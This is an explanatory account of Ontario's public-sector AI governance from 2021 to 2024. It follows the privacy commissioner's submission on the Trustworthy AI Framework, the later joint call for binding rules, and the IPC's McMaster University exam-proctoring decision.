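# The Ontario privacy commissioner's comments on the province's Trustworthy AI Framework, and the call for binding rules that followed

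## The privacy commissioner and Ontario's 2021 consultation on government AI

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC, which also refers to the commissioner's office) is an officer of the provincial legislature who oversees Ontario's access-to-information and privacy laws independently of the government. In June 2021, Commissioner Patricia Kosseim responded to a public consultation on the government's planned Trustworthy AI Framework, a set of guidelines for its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). She broadly welcomed the plan. By May 2023, her office was calling for binding rules across the whole public sector, and in 2024 the legislature passed a statute that lets the government regulate public-sector AI.

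### The office and its powers

Most of the IPC's work on government comes from two statutes. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) applies to provincial institutions, and the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA) applies to local ones. In an open letter to a provincial minister, *Government of Ontario’s Promoting Trust and Confidence in Ontario’s Data Economy*, Kosseim's predecessor, Brian Beamish (2019), counted over 300 institutions under FIPPA, including ministries, universities and hospitals, and over 1,200 under MFIPPA, including municipalities, police services and school boards.

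Both acts let people request government records, and both restrict how institutions collect, use and disclose personal information. Kosseim (2021), in *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government’s Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to two FIPPA provisions that bear on automated decisions. An institution must take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate and up to date before using it. A person can also ask the institution to correct its file and, if it declines, require it to attach a statement of disagreement. Both provisions depend on someone being able to find the error, which is hard when the error is an inference inside a statistical model.

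The commissioner's power to enforce these acts was uneven in 2021. She could issue binding orders on access requests, but on privacy complaints she could only order an institution to stop a collection practice or destroy information it had collected in breach of the acts. If the complaint concerned improper use, disclosure or retention, Beamish explained, the office could only make recommendations. For example, if a ministry lawfully collected data to run a benefit programme and then improperly used it to train a model, the IPC could investigate and publish its view, but it could not order the ministry to stop. The office could make privacy orders under some other laws, including the province's health privacy statute, and Beamish asked the government to extend that power to FIPPA and MFIPPA. The government had not done so when Kosseim wrote her submission.

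The IPC's policy advice has no legal force. When the government consults, the IPC is one respondent among many, and ministers may ignore its recommendations. In his September 2019 letter, for example, Beamish urged the province to "move swiftly" towards a directive like the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which had taken effect that April. Automated decision-making means technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. The federal directive requires departments to give plain-language notice before such a decision and a meaningful explanation after it. They must also complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risks. Almost two years later Ontario still had nothing comparable, as the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, observed in its submission to the consultation, *Ontario's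 Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021).

### From a data strategy to an AI framework

AI entered Ontario's provincial policy through a data strategy. The government opened consultations on the strategy in February 2019 with a 13-question survey, which drew around 770 entries in 31 days, according to MobileSyrup's *Nearly 80 percent Ontarians want better personal commerical data protection* (2019). That summer it published a paper on public trust, *Discussion paper 1* (Government of Ontario, 2019). The paper covers data breaches, manipulation, surveillance and automated decisions. It gives concrete examples of algorithmic bias, such as a program that flags tax filers at risk of non-compliance and could unfairly target small businesses because of their size. The government described algorithmic impact assessments as a promising tool but did not propose to require them.

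The audience was small. The Government of Ontario's *Data Strategy consultation* (2019) lists three roundtables in Toronto in July 2019, with 16 technology executives at the first, 41 people from civil society, academia and industry at the second, and 82 members of the public at the third.

A second line of work came from the province's open data programme. After a public event in 2019, officials drafted two documents on AI, one about transparency and one about ethics. In June 2020 they posted both for comment on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and labelled them "alpha", the software term for an early test version. The ethics document, the Government of Ontario's *AI Principles*, had six points. Some were quite specific. Before a system goes into use, the organization must identify who will answer for its results, and designers should build in a way to halt it completely.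 Others were loose, and the drafters wrote that they had left "good and fair" vague on purpose so that designers would have to think about everyone a system affects. The principles were not binding, but the drafters encouraged readers "to adopt as much of the principles as possible".

The government said it turned to a fuller framework because people who commented on the alpha documents wanted clearer guidance. In January 2021 it also extended its internal open data directive to cover algorithms and began to list them in the public data catalogue.

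The Government of Ontario released *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy* on 30 April 2021, after hearing, by its own count, from more than 1,300 individuals and organizations over two years. Much of the strategy concerns broadband, digital identity and online services, but one paragraph announces "the province's first Artificial Intelligence Framework" and promises "beta" guidelines and principles that spring. The consultation on the framework opened a week later.

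### What the government put to the public

The consultation ran from 7 May to 4 June 2021. The Ontario Digital Service, the government's in-house digital unit, ran an online survey, took submissions by email and joined virtual events hosted by community groups. Ontario later reported 30 participating groups and five public meetings, with a panel of six outsiders overseeing the process. Those figures are in the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021), which Ontario filed with the partnership, an international body whose member governments draw up reform promises with civil society. The AI framework was to supply the plan's content, which is probably why the government presented its proposals as "commitments" and "actions".

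Ontario officials planned a modest first step and did not propose a bill. "To start, we will create guidelines for the government's use of AI", they wrote in the Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021), the consultation web page.

The page set out three draft commitments and the problem behind each. "No AI in secret" reflected the concern that people cannot trust a system or contest its decisions unless they know the government is using it. "AI use Ontarians can trust" called for rules to ensure that anyone who builds, buys or uses AI puts safeguards in place before the technology goes into service, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Under "AI that serves all Ontarians", the government said it feared that, as adoption spread, AI could entrench discrimination, enable harmful surveillance and threaten privacy. It proposed holding vendors to high standards and giving people clear ways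 to challenge outcomes.

Each commitment came with three potential actions, and the survey asked people to rank the three by importance. The table lists the nine actions in the order respondents chose.

| Commitment | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address bias, such as a right to contest a decision and a right to opt out | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine or when an algorithm makes a decision about them | Explain how Ontario collects data for use in algorithms |
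| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk, and determine whether they need audits or human oversight | Recommend updates to rules, laws and guidance, including whether to adopt a risk-based approach | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organizations to mitigate potential harms, for example through rules on data sets and documentation | Assess whether to prohibit AI in certain uses where vulnerable populations are at extremely high risk | Develop a standard for "trustworthy AI" with industry and civil society, and a process to certify vendors |

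These promises differ greatly in strength. The government must tell people when an algorithm is deciding about them or break its promise, but it can keep a promise to assess whether to prohibit something without prohibiting anything. Only one of the nine actions mentions laws, and in that one the government promised to deliver recommendations. None proposes an independent body to oversee government AI.

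The wording of one action also changed. The original text survives in the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021), which reproduces all nine actions as headings. There, the proposed rights against biased AI were a "right to explainability", a right to contest and a right to opt out. In the results that the government published afterwards, the "right to explainability" had become a "right to plain language". This may have been just an editor simplifying a web page, but a right to plain language is much weaker, because a person can receive a plainly worded refusal without learning how the system reached it.

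### What the government said it heard

According to the government's summary, respondents worried about their privacy and wanted to know when the government was using algorithms and for what. They wanted to be able to contest a harmful result and have a human review it on request. They asked for an inventory of the tools in use, regular audits, and the same rules for companies that serve the government. They also said people who prefer not to deal with an AI system should have an alternative that is no worse. Lilian Bahgat, a lawyer at a legal aid clinic in Windsor, told the Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* that the move to digital courts and tribunals had already left most of the clinic's clients behind because they lacked stable data plans and digital skills.

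The summary reveals less about the calls for legislation. The government illustrated the feedback with unattributed quotations, two of which come from public bodies' submissions. One is from the Law Commission, with a few words added to explain the term "black box". The other is from the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) and begins "Set out in the legislation and Framework a recognition of human rights values". The government's own bullet points mention only "clear rules, processes, and tools" and omit that institutional respondents had asked for a statute.

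The rankings should also be read with caution. The government published the order of the actions but no margins, and neither the results page nor its data catalogue gives the number of respondents. (The count of about 770 is from the 2019 survey.) Anyone could answer anonymously, so the results describe the people who chose to take part and cannot be taken to represent Ontarians in general. The civil liberties association refused to rank the actions because it considered all of them necessary and thought the government might drop whatever came second or third.

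Even the raw data were slow to appear. An early catalogue entry, the Ontario Digital Service's *Survey results* (2021), carried a notice that officials were still reviewing whether they could release the data. In September 2021 Ontario stated in its open government plan that the data were available, but the catalogue lists the release date as 1 December 2022. The spreadsheet, the Government of Ontario's *Responses to Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey* (2022), came with a warning that some of the rankings "may be unreliable because the questions were not clear".

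### Legislation and oversight in the other submissions

The written submissions are better evidence of what informed respondents wanted, and three of them give context for the IPC's submission. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), the Law Commission and the civil liberties association all addressed whether the framework should be law and who should check that the government was following it. The nine actions had left these questions vague or omitted them.

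The Law Commission, the OHRC and the civil liberties association all wanted legislation. The Law Commission, which gave the fullest argument, wrote that ethical guidelines lack specificity and depend on voluntary compliance, so they can supplement legal duties but cannot replace them. A statute would also mean that any later change to the rules had to go through the legislature, in public view. The Law Commission wanted the government to commit to using no high-risk AI until the framework was in force, and to apply the framework to municipalities, police, courts and tribunals as well as ministries. The OHRC also asked the province to enact the framework and to act with caution until it had. As an Ontario example of the risks, its submission cited a 2020 review which found that the Peel District School Board had vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that appeared to screen out qualified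 racialized candidates, because it favoured people who resembled earlier hires. The civil liberties association accepted a framework of principles as "a significant first step", but held that rules and guidance would be inadequate "without the force of law behind them".

They differed more on oversight. The OHRC was the most specific, asking for the law to establish independent monitoring by an oversight body with jurisdiction to address systemic problems and hold the government to account. This was meant to ensure that audits for bias were continuous and their results public. The Law Commission listed independent oversight among the things the statute should contain, but did not say which institution should provide it. The civil liberties association called for mandatory audits and consequences for non-compliance, but named no body to impose them.

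Like the OHRC and the Law Commission, Kosseim wanted strong, independent oversight, and her office offered to help design it. She was the most cautious of the four about legislation. She did not ask the government to put the framework into a statute, and she described guidelines as "an important early step".

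## What the commissioner asked for in June 2021

Kosseim (2021) made her submission in an open letter of 4 June to Peter Bethlenfalvy, the president of Ontario's Treasury Board, on the day the consultation closed. She described the contents as "preliminary views", mainly on the framework's scope, specificity and accountability measures. Three of the submission's fourteen numbered considerations concern scope, and the other eleven address the government's three commitments in turn. Kosseim supported all three commitments but thought they needed more detail to achieve their aims.

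### Scope

The government had used "AI" and "algorithm" side by side, so it was unclear which systems it meant to govern. Kosseim offered working definitions. An algorithm is any set of instructions for solving a problem, whether in software, a spreadsheet or mathematics. An AI model is an often very complex algorithm that people either write by hand or build from training data through machine learning. An AI system uses one or more models in a particular setting. For automated decision-making, she borrowed the federal directive's definition, which depends on how the technology affects human judgement. Her example was software that checks an application for a government benefit against fixed criteria, which she wrote would probably count as an algorithm but not as an AI system.

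A framework limited to AI would give no rights to an applicant wrongly refused by a simpler program, even though the harm to that person is the same. Kosseim did not choose between broad and narrow coverage. She saw a case for broad coverage because rights should not depend on the technology behind a decision, and a case for narrow coverage because narrower rules can be more specific.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal directive covers both AI and simple rule-based software if it assists or replaces an official's judgement. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would therefore cover the benefit checker if its criteria came from officials' own judgement, but not if they came straight from a regulation.

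Kosseim also wanted the government to name the institutions that the framework would bind. She gave examples of AI already in use or under trial:

- St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto predicted daily emergency visits from past attendance, the weather and local events.
- Some universities monitored remote exams with software that analysed students' keyboard activity, webcam footage and microphones, a practice on which the IPC would later rule.
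- Police services were exploring facial recognition.
- The province had worked with outside organizations to count the people in cars in toll lanes.
- A government chatbot told business owners about grants.

A framework for ministries alone would miss hospitals, universities and police services. The commissioner asked the government to say which institutions the framework would cover but, unlike the Law Commission, did not say which ones it should cover.

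She was more pointed about back-office uses, asking the government to consider the systems it uses for policy development, forecasting and cybersecurity as well as the public-facing ones on which the consultation had concentrated. She accepted that some back-office systems might need a degree of confidentiality. Her request went beyond the federal model, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in the version then in force, applied only to external services.

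Kosseim also wanted the rules to apply to all four stages of an AI system's life, as defined by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Developers first set objectives, collect data and build a model. They then test how well it performs, put it into service, and monitor it in operation, returning to an earlier stage if the results are poor. Her reason was that a ministry that subscribes to a vendor's cloud service may become involved only at the third stage, but it inherits any problems from the first two. The federal directive, by contrast, excluded systems in test environments.

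### Transparency and accountability

Under "No AI in secret", the government had proposed rights to address bias. Kosseim replied that people should be able to contest any error, whatever its source. A system can be wrong because its designers took an unsuitable approach, its programmers implemented it badly, or its data are inaccurate. For example, a program with no bias against an applicant might still refuse a benefit after using an out-of-date income figure. The consultation page was inconsistent about this, since the government had also written that success would include a right to contest a decision "if an error is made".

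The commissioner wanted people to be able to challenge the use of a system as well as its results. A surveillance tool may be accurate and unbiased and still seriously affect the people it monitors, and correcting individual mistakes would not address that effect.

People need information to make such challenges, and Kosseim described several reasons it may be missing. Some machine learning models are so complex that nobody can readily follow how they reach their results. Vendors may withhold details to protect their intellectual property, and institutions may fail to document models buried inside larger systems. The federal directive addressed vendor secrecy by requiring departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, and to let outsiders audit them, but Kosseim did not ask Ontario for an equivalent rule.

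The commissioner asked for broader disclosure. The government had offered to explain how it collects data for algorithms, and she wanted it to disclose which data it collects, so that people could check them. She also wanted it to publish the purpose of each system and find ways to show publicly that the system achieves it. If the evidence showed that a system no longer worked, she wanted people to be able to call for its withdrawal. Checking whether a system achieves its purpose is useful because a government could be completely open about a system that does not work.

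Kosseim thought the framework paid too little attention to accountability, by which she meant complying with the rules and being able to demonstrate it. She asked the government to make it a fourth commitment, with four building blocks:

- a governance structure that records who approves risk assessments and decides where a human must intervene
- a designated person who oversees compliance and answers the public's questions
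- standards for when to consult outsiders, such as a review board for high-risk systems
- a channel through which people can report unlawful or unauthorized uses without fear of reprisal

Much of this came from the *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators. The resolution lists twelve measures for organizations that develop or use AI, including human intervention on request and a whistleblowing channel. Kosseim wrote that the IPC had sponsored it, although the only Canadian regulators on the published list of sponsors are the federal and Quebec ones. The assembly had surveyed 38 of its members beforehand, and only half thought that organizations in their jurisdictions were ready even to keep records of how they assess, design and use AI. That supports her emphasis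 on internal structures, since an institution without records cannot demonstrate compliance.

### Machine learning and privacy principles

Kosseim explained why machine learning fits poorly with privacy law. Privacy statutes are based on the idea that an organization should collect only the personal information it needs, use it for the purpose it was collected for, and then dispose of it.

Machine learning makes each of these limits harder to maintain. Models typically perform best when trained on large and varied data, which gives developers a reason to collect more. Organizations often train them on information they already hold, which people supplied for another purpose. Deletion is also less effective, because a model trained on a former student's file may retain information from it even after the school board erases the file.

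Kosseim asked the government to say whether its risk-based approach would cover every use of AI, including those that appear to involve no personal information. De-identification removes details that link data to a person, to make the data safe to share, but researchers had shown that machine learning models could re-identify large portions of data sets that people had thought anonymous. A ministry might therefore wrongly conclude that a project involves no personal information and skip the privacy review.

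Kosseim left the conflict between the technology and the principles unresolved. The IPC later co-sponsored a firmer answer, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), in which regulators insisted that the old principles apply to AI training. They said developers should first consider whether they can train a model without personal data, reuse data only for a compatible purpose, with consent or with legal authority, and guard against attempts to extract personal data from a finished model. They also wanted people to be able to request deletion, but they did not explain how a developer would remove one person's influence from a trained model, so the retention problem Kosseim described in 2021 is still open.

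### Risk assessment and human oversight

The government had promised only to assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool. Kosseim pointed out that one tool would not be enough. Most algorithmic impact assessments examine whether an automated decision is explainable, auditable and fair, while a privacy impact assessment examines a programme's risks to personal information before the programme starts. Neither replaces security testing in which specialists try to break into the system. She wanted Ontario to build on existing methods and define which systems need which assessment, and when.

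The federal questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, shows what such an assessment involves. As of May 2026, it had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places a system at one of four impact levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, is at Level III, "high impact". With enough mitigation, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. This change matters because the directive requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Levels I and II.

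Departments answer these questions about their own projects, so outsiders can check the answers only if they are published. Kosseim encouraged Ontario to publish its assessments "wherever feasible", or at least summaries. Her request was weaker than the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which already required federal departments to release their final results. The amended directive now requires departments to publish the assessment before a system goes into production, along with at least a summary of any expert review that the directive requires.

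An assessment describes a system at one point in time, and the system may change afterwards. Kosseim gave the example of police who use facial recognition in high-security facilities and adopt safeguards suited to those places after an assessment leads them to do so. If they then extend it to other kinds of facilities for more general surveillance, the assessment no longer describes how they use it, even though the software may be the same.

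In a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand, a secure site with 200 visitors a day would have a false match about every five days. Across public buildings with 100,000 visitors a day, there would be 100 false matches daily, mostly among people who had no reason to expect a scan. Safeguards designed for the secure site, such as having an officer check every match, might fail with that many matches.

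Kosseim suggested that certain changes should automatically trigger a new assessment, such as a departure from the system's intended use or a drop in its effectiveness. The federal directive already required an update when a system's functionality or scope changed. Under the Government of Canada's later guide, a department must treat a system as new if it changes the population the system affects or uses the system for another service. Routine maintenance and security patches do not count. By that standard, the expansion in her example would need a new assessment.

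The commissioner asked for clear criteria for when a person must intervene, and for the funding, training and institutional support to make that human oversight effective. Funding matters because an official with hundreds of cases a day has little choice but to approve what the computer recommends.

The IPC later co-sponsored a fuller account of the problem, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). It describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and lists what an overseer needs, including enough time, relevant information and the freedom to disagree without fear of repercussions. It suggests testing overseers by deliberately giving them incorrect decisions to see whether they notice, and checking samples when a system makes too many decisions for people to check each one. It also warns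 that oversight cannot make up for fundamental flaws in a system.

Kosseim's remaining request under this commitment concerned existing law. Recent FIPPA amendments allowed ministries to share personal information with each other and with special data integration units, and it was unclear whether those units would use AI. Ontario was also considering a private-sector privacy law. Because companies build many of the systems governments use, she wanted consistent rights in both sectors, including a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

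### Prohibitions, oversight and the public good

The government had offered to consider banning AI in certain uses where vulnerable populations were at extremely high risk. Kosseim wanted it to consider banning any use that could significantly harm Ontarians' human rights, not only those affecting vulnerable groups. She cited the European Union's proposed AI regulation, which would prohibit practices that posed an "unacceptable risk", and a three-year Californian ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, reportedly meant to allow time for better safeguards. She did not name any use that Ontario should ban, but she asked the government to add a statement like one in British guidance, which tells officials to consider before they start whether an automated system is appropriate at all.

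Kosseim argued for independent oversight because a person turned down by an AI system knows only about that decision and cannot tell whether the system treats a whole group unfairly. She wanted an overseer to audit systems without waiting for a complaint, and a way for individuals to challenge their own results. She did not say who should do this. The candidates included the IPC, the OHRC, the provincial ombudsman and a data authority that the government had just proposed, and she warned that overlapping roles could confuse people who wanted to contest a decision.

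She also reminded the government that it already had rules to build on. FIPPA has an accuracy rule, officials have long been expected to give reasons under administrative law, and government bodies must keep records. She thought building on these duties would "help demystify AI". It would also make it harder to argue that the technology is too new for ordinary rules, although she did not say this.

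Kosseim drew the fourteenth consideration from her office's experience. While choosing its strategic priorities, the IPC had proposed one called "Responsible Use of Data for Good". The IPC's advisers asked whose good it meant, who would decide, and whether some boundaries should hold regardless of the benefits. Kosseim thought the promise of "AI that serves all Ontarians" raised the same questions, and that the government should consult on them before it certified any vendor as trustworthy.

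### A cautious submission

Kosseim said at the outset that her comments would be general and would not set out "specific policy directions or proposals". She did not ask Ontario to pass a statute or issue a binding directive, although she repeatedly cited the federal directive as a model. Beamish had asked for a binding directive in 2019.

There were good reasons for this restraint. The government was at an early stage, and even the Law Commission of Ontario, which made much firmer demands, accepted that the government wanted "big picture" ideas. The IPC would also have to work with whatever framework emerged, and Kosseim asked for a regular dialogue about it. Keeping the advice general also helped it stay relevant. Kosseim described the AI of 2021 as narrowly focused on particular problems, which is no longer true of general-purpose language models. Her points about reassessment and properly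 funded oversight still apply to those models.

The drawback was that the government could follow much of the advice without doing very much. Under five of the fourteen headings, the commissioner asked it to define or clarify something. For example, it could fully meet her request to name the institutions covered by stating that the framework applied only to ministries, and not to hospitals or police. She set no deadlines and no minimum standard.

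Kosseim cited two resolutions that took stronger positions than hers. In 2019, Canada's privacy commissioners jointly called for a legislative framework for AI, according to *Canadian Privacy Officials Urge Update of Country's Data Privacy Laws* (2019), a summary of their resolution by the law firm Fox Rothschild. In 2020, the Global Privacy Assembly encouraged governments to consider changing their data protection laws to make accountability for AI a clear legal duty, and 68% of the regulators in its survey ranked legislative change as the most important thing governments could do. Kosseim used the 2019 resolution to show that AI challenges privacy principles and the 2020 one to define accountability, but she did not repeat either call for legislation.

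Her caution about where to place the oversight body is easier to defend, because the Law Commission was also unsure and the IPC had an obvious interest in the answer. But she did not repeat Beamish's request for stronger enforcement powers under FIPPA and MFIPPA, which she could have done without settling that question.

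## From advice to a call for binding rules, 2021 to May 2024

Kosseim's submission left the government free to choose what form its AI rules would take. The form matters because institutions can decline to follow guidance. A government can issue binding rules itself, as the federal Treasury Board did with its directive on automated decisions, but it can later weaken them without a vote. If the rules are in a statute, only the legislature can change them. A statute can also give an independent regulator the power to enforce them.

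Between June 2021 and May 2023, the IPC went from welcoming guidance on public-sector AI to calling for binding rules. During that time, it asked for statutory rules only for private companies and police use of facial recognition.

### What the government produced

After the consultation closed, the Ontario Digital Service planned to report on the feedback in July 2021, according to the Law Times. The Government of Ontario then promised to "create and share actions under each commitment" that fall, which it said would form the framework. It had an open government plan by September, but this imposed no legal duties on ministries or hospitals.

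The government also released a "beta" version of its six ethical principles on an undated web page, *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*. In June 2021, Kosseim had cited only the alpha version, and in May 2023 her office referred to "draft principles and guidelines", so the beta text probably appeared between those dates. Its wording was softer. The government had encouraged readers of the alpha version to adopt as much of it as possible, but asked readers of the beta version only to "consider to what degree" their organizations could adopt it.

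The same page introduces an AI Expert Working Group of nine people, mostly from universities, companies and research bodies, whose job was to give the government "advice and recommendations". The member list dates from 2022 or later, because it credits the chair, University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, with books published that year. Scassa also advised the IPC, which made her its first scholar-in-residence in September 2022.

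In February 2024, Kosseim wrote in a decision about McMaster University that "no current law or binding policy" specifically governed AI in Ontario's public sector (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001*, 2024). She described the framework as still in development.

### Statutory rules in narrower areas

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) was firmer about companies. In 2021 the government published a white paper on a possible private-sector privacy law, and the IPC responded that September with *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's White Paper on Modernizing Privacy*. The government had already drafted provisions for a statute, so the IPC could comment on legal wording, which probably explains some of the difference in tone.

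The white paper proposed prohibiting organizations from using automated systems to make decisions that may significantly affect a person, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorized it, or the person had expressly consented.

The prohibition covered technology that assists or replaces a human, so it would have treated a loan officer who consults a computer-generated score the same way as a program that refuses loans by itself. The European Union's data protection law restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to keep a person involved. The IPC did not choose between the two approaches, but asked the government to decide whether it mainly wanted to encourage human involvement or to give people more control over any significant decision, and to draft the law accordingly.

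It objected more strongly to the exceptions. The exception for contracts closely resembled a general permission for business activities elsewhere in the proposal, but lacked its safeguards. The exception for decisions authorized by law seemed to allow automated processing on any ground that already permitted other processing. With exceptions this wide, the prohibition might protect people no better than the ordinary rules.

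The IPC also asked for several duties that it had not pressed on the government in June:

- Organizations would have to assess a system's algorithmic impacts before using it for significant decisions, and review its actual effects afterwards.
- They would have to keep records of those decisions, because a right to see the information behind a decision is useless if nobody has kept it.
- Profiles of people would count as personal information whether or not they were accurate. The IPC pointed out that a correct prediction can also harm someone, for example by revealing a genetic trait.

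The IPC wanted the legislature to control exceptions to the consent requirement. The government wanted the power to add, by regulation, new business activities for which companies could use personal information without consent. The IPC asked it to drop that power because regulations avoid the "checks and balances" of amending a law. However, it was content to leave the details of impact assessments to regulation or guidance.

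The office told the government that much of the reasoning in its June submission applied equally to companies. It did not argue that ministries should face the same legal duties as companies.

The next request for legislation came in May 2022, when Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners jointly recommended a law on police use of facial recognition. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) described the recommendation in its 2022 annual report, *The Vision of a Modern and Effective Regulator* (2023). The law would define when police could and could not use the technology, and require each use to be necessary and proportionate. The commissioners also issued guidance on police duties under existing law, because it was unclear when the technology was lawful.

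Kosseim's requests about AI in general were still milder. In a July 2022 blog post, *Privacy and humanity on the brink*, she urged the government to consult more, particularly with the marginalized groups most affected by algorithmic decisions. She also wanted it to fund research and help institutions learn to carry out privacy and human rights assessments.

### The joint statement of May 2023

On 25 May 2023 the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission called for binding rules for the whole public sector in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023). They commended the "foundation" proposed in the 2021 framework and the accompanying draft principles and guidelines, but said the government urgently needed to establish "a binding set of robust and granular rules" covering safety, privacy, accountability,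 transparency and human rights.

They did not define "robust" or "granular", but the demand for granular rules addresses a weakness of the government's principles, which were partly vague by design.

The IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission jointly asked for binding rules but not for a statute, so the government could have met their demand, at least for ministries, by issuing a compulsory directive. Asking for binding rules was new for the IPC, but the Commission had already asked for legislation in 2021.

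In the statement, the two bodies warned that AI often relies on immense volumes of personal information, which organizations may not protect properly and may have collected unlawfully. They also warned that AI systems can support inferences and decisions that people find difficult to understand or challenge. They thought these risks were worse when institutions failed to evaluate a system before and after adopting it, or did not consult the people affected about whether to use it.

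They also warned that AI can perpetuate bias even when the data have been de-identified. For example, a ministry might remove the names from old benefit files and train a model on them to flag suspicious claims. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the model may learn to do the same. Privacy law has a gap here, because FIPPA protects information about identifiable people, and a model can treat a group unfairly without using such information. This gap is also a good reason for a privacy regulator to work with a human rights commission.

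The main addition since 2021 was generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The two bodies wrote that it may create flawed or inaccurate material, which makes it harder to hold government to account. For example, if a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for an appeal, it may be unclear who is responsible.

Their last argument was that Ontario needed its own framework because neither of two pending laws would cover its public sector. The European Union was considering its Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Canadian Parliament was considering Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. This shows that Ontario had to write some rules, but not that they had to be binding, because the province could have issued guidance instead. The case for binding rules depends on whether institutions would follow guidance, which they did not discuss in the statement.

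In reply, a spokesperson for the Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery said the government was developing a framework to "ensure the transparent and accountable use of AI" across the public sector, according to Global News' *Ontario urged to develop ‘guardrails’ on public sector use of AI* (2023). The two bodies had just called that project insufficient, and the reply did not address whether the rules would bind anyone.

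The IPC published its 2022 annual report on 7 June, less than two weeks after the joint statement. In it, the IPC wrote that a "comprehensive legal or policy framework is urgently needed" for both the public and private sectors. This wording was looser than the joint statement's, since a policy need not be binding. But the IPC criticized the government more sharply, urging it to "resume its leadership stance", whereas the two bodies had asked the province in May to "continue to show leadership".

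### The case for enforcement

In an early 2024 Global News interview, *Ontario privacy commissioner feels urgency to address ‘Wild West’ risks of AI*, Kosseim explained why she wanted binding rules: "Binding rules backed up by enforcement creates the incentives that organizations need". She said her aim was to make organizations pay attention at the start, not to punish them afterwards. This is plausible, because a hospital that expects only advice can wait for a complaint before examining a product, and the prospect of an order or a fine gives it a reason to examine the product before buying it.

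When asked whether the government would listen, she said she was hopeful and thought it would have to. In response, a ministry spokesperson pointed to the expert working group, which could only give advice.

The Ottawa Business Journal's version of the story wrongly said that Kosseim had worked with privacy and technology experts to create the framework. Global News made the same claim but corrected it in an editor's note, and its amended article says that she commented during the public consultation. The framework was a government project, and she is not on the published list of working group members.

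### The McMaster University decision

The IPC's decision on exam monitoring at McMaster University, published on 28 February 2024, shows what the existing law could do about AI. A student complained in January 2021, after the pandemic moved exams online. The student did not want the university to know their name, so Kosseim opened a file on her own initiative.

McMaster used two programs made by Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from opening other files or websites during an exam and collects very little information. Respondus Monitor records students through their webcams and microphones. Its AI analyses their facial expressions, posture, gaze and speech, and flags behaviour that may indicate cheating. The instructor receives a report of the flags but needs permission from the university's academic integrity office to see a recording. McMaster said staff had reviewed recordings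 in two investigations since 2020, both of which led to misconduct charges.

Kosseim first considered whether the university could collect this information at all. Under FIPPA, the collection had to be necessary to a lawfully authorized activity. Ontario's Court of Appeal had interpreted this strictly in 2007, ruling that merely helpful information does not qualify and that an institution must achieve its purpose another way if it can.

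Both programs passed. Running exams was clearly lawful, and Kosseim accepted that Monitor collected only what it needed to work. She reached the same conclusion for the period after the pandemic, when students could again sit exams in a room with a human invigilator. This part of the decision is hard to reconcile with the court's test. If the question is what the software needs to function, almost any monitoring tool will pass once an institution has chosen it. Kosseim limited the finding to "current law" and wrote that she was troubled by McMaster's claim that it could prioritize "administrative efficiency and commercial viability, irrespective of necessity".

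McMaster did break the law in other ways. It had scattered its explanation of the software across several web pages, so students did not receive proper notice. More seriously, Respondus used samples of the recordings to improve its product and could share them with outside researchers. The samples still identified students because they showed their faces, although the company treated them as de-identified after removing names and other details. Students had not consented to this use and would not have expected their university to allow it. Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California in this way, so it could apparently have excluded Ontario data too.

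The contract was also inadequate. McMaster had no separate agreement for Monitor, so Respondus's standard online terms applied. Kosseim recommended that the university obtain a written undertaking from Respondus to stop using the recordings to improve its product without consent, and that it suspend Monitor if the company did not promptly comply. FIPPA's limits on use were binding, but the commissioner still had no power to order an institution to obey them.

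She then went beyond FIPPA and recommended further safeguards because of the risks of AI. McMaster should:

- complete an algorithmic impact assessment as well as its privacy impact assessment
- consult students, especially those from marginalized groups
- let any student choose an in-person exam
- give students an informal way to challenge a flag before a misconduct process begins
- check that Respondus had obtained its training data lawfully, and forbid it to train on McMaster students' data without their consent
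- keep monitoring the software for biased results and inappropriate uses

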